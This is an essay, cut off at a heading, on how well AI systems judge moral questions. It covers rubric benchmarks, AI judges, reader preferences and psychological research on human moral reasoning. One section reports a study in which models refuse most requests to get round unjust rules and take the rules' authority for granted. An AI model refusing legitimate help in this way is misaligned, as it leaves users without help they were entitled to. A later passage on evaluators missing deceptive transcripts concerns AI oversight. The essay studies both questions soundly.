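Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write marking criteria for the 1,000 dilemmas in *MoReBench*. In 586 dilemmas, a person needs advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked out of kindness. In the other 414, an AI system must itself decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

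Each dilemma has between 20 and 49 criteria, which makes 23,018 in all. A criterion covers a single point, and its author gave it a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed each list. A perfect answer makes every desirable point and avoids every undesirable one, so the score is in effect

100 × (weight of desirable points made + weight of undesirable points avoided) / total weight

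with minus signs ignored. An invented list for the care-home case might give +3 for recognising that the resident can decide for himself, +3 for noticing that he asked a direct question, +2 for weighing his daughter's fear, +2 for suggesting that the manager find out how much he wants to know, and −3 for recommending that she keep up the lie. An answer that got everything right except the daughter's fear would score

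100 × (3 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 13 = 85

A blank page would score 23 because it doesn't recommend the lie. In the real lists, the negative criteria carry about a tenth of the weight, so a blank page would score about 10.

Chiu and colleagues mainly marked the models' reasoning traces, or developers' summaries of them, rather than the final answers. The table gives the share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

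| What the criteria cover | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Explaining how considerations bear on one another | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Helping the person decide | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

A trace can score well on harmlessness simply by recommending nothing dangerous. Weighing considerations is harder, and in one dilemma Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the point that students who rely on an AI chess tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. The scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics or programming. In several families a smaller model beat the largest one, possibly because smaller models write longer traces, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion.

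For 30 of the dilemmas, experts also wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning, in about 500 words. Their responses averaged 0.53 out of 1 for one set of conclusions and 0.55 for the opposite set. So a score well below 1 does not show that a model reasons badly, because a sensible adviser leaves out many points that an expert could think of.

### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar suspected that models recognise more considerations than they mention in an open-ended answer. For 100 of the dilemmas, they asked models to write a list of criteria, as the philosophers had done. An AI judge then checked what share of the human list, by weight, also appeared in the model's list.

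| Model | Human criteria captured in its list | Score for its open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This is good evidence that models can identify what a philosopher would want an answer to mention. The size of the gap between the two columns is harder to interpret, because the judge applied a different test in each task. For the lists, it checked whether the model had expressed the same underlying point, which is probably easier to satisfy than a criterion that specifies how an answer must make the point.

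The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models with the human lists on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the human lists seemed to have the most points that the models' lists lacked. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the human one. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration. If we count only consequences, duties and role obligations, the totals are much closer, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the humans.

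Chiu and colleagues had told the human experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. In their last experiment, Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. For the care-home case, a criterion that required the answer to recommend "an honest and humane talk with a nurse present" might instead require it to recommend offering him the truth. This changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria, or 44%, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

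Removing details from a marking scheme makes almost any exam easier. The rise shows that the models had lost many marks because of narrow wording, but whether they deserved to lose them depends on whether the details mattered. An answer may not need to mention a nurse's presence, but it does need to explain why the daughter's fear doesn't settle the question. GPT-5.4 also helped set the standard that Zhu and Lazar then used to score it, though its gain of 19.6 points was close to the average of 18.4.

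Both experiments separate models poorly. Llama 3.2 3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, captured 81.2% of the human criteria, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Small models may have nearly as much moral knowledge as large ones, but a good list of considerations doesn't guarantee a good choice, since unpleasant stories affected Llama 3.2 3B more than any other model in Shaw's study. Zhu and Lazar say their method doesn't test whether a recommendation coheres with the weighing behind it, which is the last of their four abilities and the one that matters most to the care-home manager.

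### AI judges marking AI answers

In both studies, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether an answer met each criterion, so our estimate of an evaluator's quality depends on how accurately GPT-OSS-120B made those decisions.

Chiu and colleagues checked the judge against two experts, who marked three models' answers to 100 dilemmas. The experts agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers compared candidate judges with the experts' marks on 7,176 pairs of an answer and a criterion, using the F1 score, which falls when a judge credits a point that the answer didn't make or overlooks one that it did. GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.3% in the category where it did worst. GPT-5 was the best judge, at 77.5%, but it cost about 80 times as much.

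Errors on roughly this scale blur the differences between models. Suppose a judge credits 85% of the points an answer makes, and also credits 25% of the points it doesn't make. Two models that really make 60% and 80% of the points would score

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.61

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.73

A true difference of 20 points would look like 12.

Errors that favour one model over another would be worse. An AI judge might, for example, give higher marks to answers in its own style. GPT-OSS-120B marked its own answers in both studies, but it doesn't seem to have inflated its own scores, since Zhu and Lazar report that it got 84.5 on the rewritten criteria, lower than 12 of the other 13 models. A judge could also miss the same things as every model it marks. If all the models overlook the fact that the daughter stands to inherit, an AI judge will catch the omission when it compares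 answers with a human criterion about inheritance, but it may not when another model wrote the criteria.

Researchers can check an AI judge by comparing its judgements with people's, which avoids an endless chain of evaluators each checking the last. They have to repeat the comparison for each new question, though, because a judge that is reliable on one may be unreliable on another.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

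Suppose the care home has a rule that only relatives may open letters from the hospital, and the clear-minded resident asks a chatbot how to get his own. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested models on 1,290 requests to get round a rule. The rule is fair in the control cases. In the others, its makers had no authority to make it, its content is unjust or absurd, someone has applied it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. A language model wrote the cases, and AI checks removed any in which a politically moderate person might not see the injustice at once.

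Eighteen model configurations together declined to help with 75.4% of requests to evade bad rules, either by refusing outright or by offering sympathy and alternatives. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. They declined 59.6% of the bad-rule requests that didn't call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. Grok 4 helped people evade bad rules most often, 58.0% of the time, but it also helped them evade fair rules 33.5% of the time. None of the GPT-5.4 configurations helped with more than 10.8% of requests to evade bad rules.

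A model can decline to help without judging that the rule is fair, so Pattison and colleagues are too quick to call some of these refusals failures of moral reasoning. A model cannot check the user's story, and a cautious person might agree that the rule is unjust and still suggest a lawyer. The model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, and in more than half of the refusals.

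The other 42.5% of responses are better evidence of poor judgement, because in these the model took the rule's authority for granted. The true share is probably higher, since GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, too often labelled them as examining the rule. Two people checked 200 of its classifications. Their agreement with it was almost perfect on whether a response helped (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93) but much lower on whether the response examined the rule (0.59 and 0.51). When GPT-5.4 labelled a response as not examining the rule, the reviewers' consensus agreed 96% of the time.

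The study measured what models do for users, not how they grade other models. But an evaluator with the same habit, scoring transcripts for a developer, would mark down an assistant that helped the old man read his own letter.

### What readers prefer

Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 university students. The readers, who didn't know that a computer was involved, rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, but not as more compassionate. Their preference for GPT-4 on overall quality was consistent but mild, with a median of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (always choosing GPT-4) to +10 (always choosing the student). Once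 the researchers revealed that a computer had written half of the passages, 80% of the readers correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time.

Students who have just begun philosophy are an easy standard to beat. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) first compared GPT-3.5 with a representative sample of Americans, then set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

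Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also used Appiah's column, and they asked experts as well as the public. Their first study, from 2023, used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised his replies. They gave GPT-4 one of his answers as a model of style. Readers who didn't know the source chose between the two pieces of advice:

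| Readers | How often they chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |

Only the public's preference was statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts found the two sources equally valuable, but just 11 experts took part in this comparison. The 95% confidence interval for their odds of choosing GPT-4 ran from 0.51 to 3.00, which corresponds to choosing it 34% to 75% of the time, so the experts might have clearly preferred either source.

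These models are several generations old, and newer ones may well please readers more. It is less clear what the readers were responding to. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style. GPT-4's passages in their experiment were also about a quarter longer than the students'. Meincke and colleagues matched the style more closely, but they too say they cannot separate the substance of the advice from how well GPT-4 expressed it. *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, a July 2026 Penn Today article on the study, reports Appiah's own explanation that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average".

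### Knowing who wrote the answer

Meincke and colleagues' second study, with 642 participants, tested whether the source of advice matters. People who saw only the dilemmas said they would prefer advice from an AI to advice from a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both pieces of advice with the authors' names chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time, and those who read them without names chose it 53.7% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to the change of question. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the difference of about 7 points between them must come from the labels.

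Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked 230 people to guess whether a person or an AI model had written each answer to a moral question. The questions came from 60 short scenarios, including whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. For each scenario, 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, each run 30 times, had answered yes or no and given a justification. The raters earned a bonus for each correct guess. They identified the source of 64% of the answers when the older model had written half of them, and 71% when the newer model had. They relied on length, typing errors and use of the first person.

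In the most troubling dilemmas, such as the footbridge, raters agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. Yet across the experiment they agreed less with answers they believed were AI-made, whether or not an AI had written them. Garcia and colleagues explain this as favouritism towards one's own group. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that raters guessed an answer was AI-made because they disliked it. Meincke and colleagues' study is better evidence of bias because they randomly chose which participants saw the authors' names.

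Garcia and colleagues also had a model rewrite the older model's answers to look human, and the preference for AI answers in the troubling dilemmas disappeared. Style may not have been the only cause of the preference, because the model was told to cut each answer to under 120 characters as well as to add spelling mistakes. A justification that short has little room for reasons, so the raters may have been reacting to the loss of substance as much as of polish.

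### Opinion, persuasion and reasoning

A high rating from readers shows that an evaluation persuaded or pleased them. It doesn't show that the reasoning is good, or even that most people would have reached the same verdict unaided. Suppose 70% of a town thinks a care-home manager was right to withhold a diagnosis from a clear-minded man. An evaluator that defends her matches majority opinion, and if its defence raises approval to 85%, it has also persuaded people. It could do both without considering whether the man is entitled to hear his own diagnosis. A careful argument that he is entitled to hear it would contradict the majority view and might persuade nobody.

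Researchers can also overestimate how well a model matches human opinion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and +2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and +4, the correlation is 1, even though the model's ratings are twice as extreme. This difference could matter a great deal when an evaluator decides which transcripts are bad enough to report.

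Good reasoning is harder to measure than agreement, because someone has to judge the reasons. The psychologist Maximilian Maier, quoted in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, warns that people's high opinion of models' advice does not make it more sound. He and his colleagues found that models were biased towards answering either "yes" or "no", a bias that people did not share. Someone reading a single fluent answer could not notice this bias, because it shows only when someone asks the same question the other way round.

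Testers could vary substance and style separately to find out how far readers' ratings depend on the reasons. They would write a strong and a weak argument about the care-home case, each in a polished and a clumsy version. If readers rated the polished weak argument above the clumsy strong one, their ratings of AI advice would be poor evidence of its quality. The ratings would deserve more trust if readers ranked the strong argument higher in both styles. Experts would probably separate substance from style better than the public, though a study would need many more than 11 of them.

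### "Good" where reasonable people disagree

All of this assumes that some evaluations are better than others, but for many dilemmas experts disagree about which are better. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learnt from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would approximate the advice of the ethicist who trained it.

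Chiu and colleagues avoid this problem by marking the reasoning, not the conclusion. To test whether their criteria favoured one side, they compared the experts' traces for opposite conclusions and found no significant difference in scores (0.53 and 0.55). But they had assigned the first group's conclusions at random. If the criteria favoured telling the truth in one dilemma and keeping a secret in another, the two biases would tend to cancel out in the average. To detect such biases, they would need several traces for each side of the same dilemma.

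The choice of experts matters too, because 83% of the 53 came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and ethicists from elsewhere might give the daughter's wishes more weight. Chiu and colleagues' smaller set of 150 dilemmas deals with disagreement over which moral theory to follow by asking models to reason within a named one. The models averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% for a theory that derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. A high score shows that a model can apply a theory, but not that anyone should follow it.

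Even when people disagree about a hard case, some answers are better than others. Under any reasonable moral theory, it would be wrong for the manager to hide the diagnosis so that the resident keeps paying his fees. A good evaluation of a disputed case should therefore get the facts right, answer the best opposing argument, and reach a verdict that informed and careful people could defend. This standard rules out many answers, though it can allow more than one verdict.

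Testers can also check whether an evaluator accurately reports how disputed a question is. Suppose 19 of 20 medical ethicists condemn the manager's lie, but split 11 to 9 on whether she should have raised the diagnosis before the resident asked. A good evaluator would be much more confident about the lie than about the silence. One that was equally sure of both would mislead her about the silence, even if its verdict agreed with the majority.

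## Whether human moral judgement meets the same standard

Critics of AI evaluators point out that an evaluator's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and that it feels nothing for the old man in the care home. But people have some of the same failings. A night carer who hears about the manager's lie may call it wrong at once, think of reasons afterwards, and keep her verdict even when a colleague rebuts them all. Few people would say she was only imitating moral judgement.

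This suggests a reply to the critics, known as the parity argument. Let R be whatever the critic says an evaluator lacks:

1. Much ordinary human moral judgement doesn't meet R.
2. That judgement is still moral reasoning, and not an imitation of it.
3. So failing to meet R doesn't make a judgement an imitation of moral reasoning.

The philosophers Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor say that a moral agent must understand "the fabric of moral life" in a holistic and richly embodied way. Semler doubts that most people meet this standard, since intuitions often drive their judgements and even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views coherent.

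Whether the argument works depends on which requirement R stands for. Critics often propose that reasons should produce the verdict or that the judge should have certain feelings, and psychologists have studied both requirements.

### Holding on to a verdict

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and construct their reasoning afterwards. His best-known evidence is an interview study that he and two colleagues wrote up in 2000 but never published in a journal. About 30 students at the University of Virginia heard several stories, including one about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers also invited the students to sign away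 their souls and to drink juice after a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in it.

An interviewer challenged the students' reasons. If someone mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception. At first 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt calls this "moral dumbfounding".

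Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that such students still had reasons but had stopped giving them. They interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings and never changed their verdict. Of these 21, 15 endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students concerned said they had felt pressed to answer as if nobody would be harmed, or had assumed they were supposed to.

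In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings, meaning those who accepted that the act was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. After interviewing the four, the researchers found one who stood by his condemnation and couldn't or wouldn't resolve the inconsistency. They therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

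That rate is misleadingly low, because most of the 53 students had a reason and so could not have been dumbfounded. Comparing students with and without a reason is more informative. About 36 of the 53 condemned the siblings. Four of these were among the 14 students who had no reason to condemn them (29%), which leaves about 32 of the 39 who had one (82%). Verdicts and reasons were fairly closely linked, but this doesn't prove that the reasons came first. Someone who immediately feels that the siblings did wrong may then expect them to suffer for it, a possibility Royzman and colleagues accept.

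Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people condemn the siblings for taking a risk. Drunk driving, for example, is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. In their first experiment, with 238 Americans, people who thought harm was more likely judged the acts more wrong, with correlations of 0.64 for a story about sex between cousins and 0.42 for one about eating human flesh. In a later experiment, drawing attention to harms that could have occurred made verdicts harsher, which is good evidence that thoughts about risk can influence a verdict rather than merely follow it. But feeling may matter too. In another experiment, verdicts on the cousins correlated more closely with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61).

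Other researchers still find some dumbfounding. The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues repeated the interviews. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reports that people admitted having no reason in 17% of responses. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave an online version to people in China, India and a group of mainly Middle Eastern and North African countries. After a series of counterarguments, participants could choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Between 9% and 38% did so, depending on the story and the country.

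These figures may be too high. In India, 26% chose this answer about pushing someone off the footbridge to stop the trolley, although killing someone is an obvious reason to object. The counterarguments may have led them to give up. Anyone who claimed to have a reason also had to type it on the next page, so some may have chosen this answer because it was quicker.

Dumbfounding therefore gives the parity argument only modest support. It shows that some people keep moral verdicts they can't defend, at least about strange cases that researchers designed to remove the usual reasons. The care-home lie is a more ordinary case, and most people who condemn it could easily say why.

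### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how well people's reasons match their opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, while others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to fight crime and terrorism by monitoring email on a large scale.

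The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

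Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. At least one reversal went uncorrected by 69% of participants. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. Based on their unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

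Participants were not simply indifferent to these questions. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. They missed 31% of reversals even when the original answer was at one end of the scale, and those who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely than others to notice a reversal.

Suppose a woman in such a study condemns the care-home manager's lie and, minutes later, explains why families know best. She may still think the lie was wrong and be explaining a view she doesn't hold. Or she may have changed her mind without noticing, in which case these could be her real reasons for her new view. Either way, her reasons don't explain her original answer. Hall and colleagues note that the result is also awkward for theories like Haidt's, because if gut feelings produced the verdicts, the reversed statements should have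 felt wrong.

People who fail to notice that their choice was switched don't necessarily adopt the opposite view. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, a study of 100 people, participants noticed at most 37% of switched choices, but 62% of the explanations from those who hadn't noticed still fitted their original preference. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study from Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they had missed the alteration, and their voting intentions didn't change. In the United States, however, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

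Researchers could try a similar trick on an AI evaluator by editing the record of a conversation so that the evaluator appears to have called the manager's lie permissible, then asking it why. If it defended the lie, it would be doing what many people did in the park. But those people had given their real answers a few minutes earlier and could have remembered them, whereas the evaluator may have no record of its answer except the edited one. A fairer test would be whether it rereads the case and says the earlier verdict was a mistake.

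The park study shows that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their original answer. A standard that requires every stated reason to be faithful would therefore disqualify people too. The study doesn't show how often people's reasons are wrong in ordinary life, because the researchers created the mismatch between answers and reasons.

### Judgement without the usual feelings

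Véliz and Rodogno think moral judgement depends on feeling. Nobody can remove a person's feelings to test this, so philosophers and psychologists have studied people whose emotions are unusual.

Psychopaths feel little guilt or sympathy. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals about children's misbehaviour that was either morally wrong, such as hitting another child, or only broke a convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine. The other inmates made this distinction, but the psychopaths, oddly, treated the conventional offences as wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to seem reformed.

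In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many were moral wrongs, and asked them to pick these out, so the prisoners could not simply condemn everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though intelligence and some individual psychopathic traits did. A 2018 meta-analysis found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

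These later results count against the claim that people need guilt or sympathy to tell moral wrongs from other wrongs. They don't show that psychopaths make moral judgements of their own, since a prisoner could do well on the task just by knowing what other people consider wrong. But Semler notes that even if psychopaths are not moral agents, this may be because they are bad at governing themselves, not because they lack sympathy.

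Brain injuries provide different evidence. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, is important for social emotions such as guilt and compassion. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and their colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six people with damage to this region, and to people with other brain damage or none. The six answered most scenarios much as the others did, but they were far more willing to approve of a repellent act that would save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group in hiding. An Italian team reported a similar result the same year.

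The philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that many of the scenarios didn't clearly set saving lives against a moral rule, so the answers might not reveal a utilitarian outlook. Such patients also still feel emotion. In another experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that the patients rejected unfair offers of money more often than other people did, which suggests they were easily angered.

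The injury seems to change some moral verdicts without stopping people from making them. Whether it makes the verdicts worse is partly a moral question, since many utilitarians would also say that smothering the baby is right. But in 2010 Young and her colleagues reported that people with this damage were unusually lenient towards someone who had tried to harm another person and failed, which is harder to defend. That is some evidence that good moral judgement in humans depends on emotion, even if moral judgement of some kind does not.

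In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people. She argued that autistic people have difficulty with empathy, yet some are highly conscientious and think hard about what they owe others. She concluded that moral agency doesn't require empathy. On her view, which draws on Kant, moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, and psychopaths lack this concern.

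Semler discusses an objection from Elisa Aaltola, who distinguishes cognitive empathy (representing what someone else feels) from affective empathy (feeling it with them). She describes psychopaths as good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, and autistic people as the reverse. If she is right, Kennett's comparison suggests that moral agency does require affective empathy. Semler replies that an agent with only cognitive empathy could still take everyone's feelings into account when reasoning, but concedes that no such agent exists to test this.

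Other research casts doubt on the claim that autistic people generally lack empathy. The psychologist Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues attribute much of the reduced empathy in some autistic people to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that many autistic people don't have. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people struggle to understand each other. Autistic people are therefore not good evidence that someone without empathy can be a moral agent, though Kennett may be right that conscientiousness can motivate moral conduct.

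All the people in these studies are conscious. Psychopaths feel pain and anger, and the patients with brain damage were willing to give up money when they thought an offer was unfair. The evidence is therefore about particular emotions, such as guilt and sympathy, and doesn't show whether something that feels nothing at all could make a moral judgement.

### What people are able to do

Critics of AI evaluators can accept this evidence and reply that people can reason properly even if they often don't. For example, two of the four students in Royzman's final interviews changed their views when the researchers showed them that their answers conflicted. One withdrew her condemnation of the siblings, and the other gave up the principle that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in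 which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms.

This is a good reply, but it applies to evaluators too. One unfaithful explanation doesn't show that an evaluator is incapable of reasoning, just as one unsupported verdict doesn't show this of a student. A critic would have to show that evaluators fail even under favourable conditions. For example, researchers could point out a conflict between two of an evaluator's verdicts and see whether it revises the less defensible one or gives up whichever one they question.

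Critics also say that people learn moral concepts through feeling. Blair explained his results partly this way, suggesting that children who aren't upset by other people's distress don't learn what makes hurting someone different from talking in class. In 1999 Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. People who suffer such damage as adults generally still know moral rules, but these two reasoned about moral questions at a level typical of children. Two cases are not much evidence, and the damage may have impaired their learning in ways unrelated to emotion.

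The parity argument does not rebut this objection, because almost all humans learn morality partly through feeling. Defenders of AI evaluators have to rely instead on Semler's reply that examples or definitions might be enough.

A further reply is that people answer to one another over time. Haidt's own theory emphasises how people influence one another's judgements. The carer who calls the lie "just wrong" will see her colleague again tomorrow. He may remind her that she once told a resident a similar lie, and she will have to explain the difference or change her mind. The participants in the park had no such conversation, because the experimenters stayed neutral and offered no arguments.

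Unlike most people, most AI evaluators don't have colleagues who remember what they said last week, but this difference doesn't determine whether a particular verdict involved reasoning. A dying man may think carefully about whether he treated his brother fairly, reach a conclusion and never tell anyone. He has reasoned, although nobody will ever question him about it. A critic could reply that he learnt to reason by answering to others for most of his life, but that is again a claim about how he acquired the ability.

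The parity argument also has a weakness in its second premise. If Haidt is right, the carer who condemns the lie at once has made a moral judgement without reasoning her way to it. Boghossian could say that her first reaction was not an inference, and that she began to infer only when she thought about the case later. Someone who accepts either view can't use her quick verdict to show that an evaluator reasons. It shows at most that a moral judgement doesn't always require reasoning.

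The argument still works against critics who require a moral reasoner to explain every verdict faithfully, answer every objection, or feel sympathy each time, because people who plainly can reason about morality don't always do these things. But it doesn't work against requirements that nearly all people meet, such as being conscious.

Even if the parity argument succeeds, it only removes an objection and doesn't show that AI evaluators reason morally. A judge talking in her sleep and a parrot can both say "guilty" without considering any evidence, but the judge can consider evidence when she is awake. To show that an evaluator is more like the judge, its defenders need tests such as the forty pairs of care-home cases.

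## When it matters who judges

According to the weak version of the output view, people can often ignore what kind of thing an AI evaluator is. Whether they can depends on what they want from it. In the care-home case, people might use an evaluator in four ways:

- as a warning, if the manager describes her plan to reassure the resident and asks whether she has overlooked anything;
- as evidence, if the home's ethics committee is unsure whether she acted wrongly and counts the evaluator's verdict as one indication;
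- as advice, if she asks what to do and does what it recommends;
- as a binding decision, if the home's owner lets the evaluator decide whether to dismiss her.

### A warning that someone checks

The evaluator might warn that the resident could lose a say in his treatment. The manager can confirm this by asking the resident's doctor. The weak thesis is right about a warning like this, provided she does check it.

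A manager may follow an AI evaluator's warning while thinking she is only considering it. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published an experiment in which people read advice from ChatGPT before judging a trolley problem. The advice argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. It shifted people's judgements even when they knew a chatbot had written it, yet about 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

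A reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts cannot catch the cases an evaluator misses. Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 transcripts, 40 of which contain serious deception, and flags 50, including 32 of the 40. A reviewer can read the 50 and discard the 18 false alarms, but eight serious cases remain among the 9,950 that nobody reads. A company that treats the lack of a flag as evidence that a transcript is fine needs to know how often the evaluator misses serious cases.

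### Instruments and testimony

We learn from one another differently from how we learn from thermometers. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in 2005 that a person who tells you something gives you her assurance that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. If a nurse says that a patient has no fever without checking, she has let you down and you can reasonably resent it, whereas it would make no sense to resent a broken thermometer. We can also treat people as instruments, as a doctor does when she hears a patient's slurred speech and suspects a stroke, whatever he is saying.

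The ethics committee can treat the evaluator's verdict as a reading. Suppose it has tried the evaluator on past cases that careful reviewers had already judged. The evaluator answered "wrong" in 90% of the cases that the reviewers condemned and in 20% of those they approved. If the committee starts out thinking that the manager is as likely as not to have acted wrongly, the verdict "wrong" should raise that probability to

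(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the evaluator is conscious, sincere or even reasoning. An evaluator that only predicted what medical ethicists would write might be an excellent instrument. Asking it the same question again would add little, because it would probably repeat any mistake. A second model trained on much the same text would not be a fully independent check.

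A technician can test a thermometer in melting ice, but nobody has a similar standard for wrongness. The committee compared the evaluator with careful reviewers instead, so the 82% is strictly the probability that such reviewers would condemn the manager. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the evaluator may have it too. The figures also hold only for cases like those in the trial, so when an unusual case arrives, the committee can't ignore how the evaluator reaches its judgement.

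### Deferring about right and wrong

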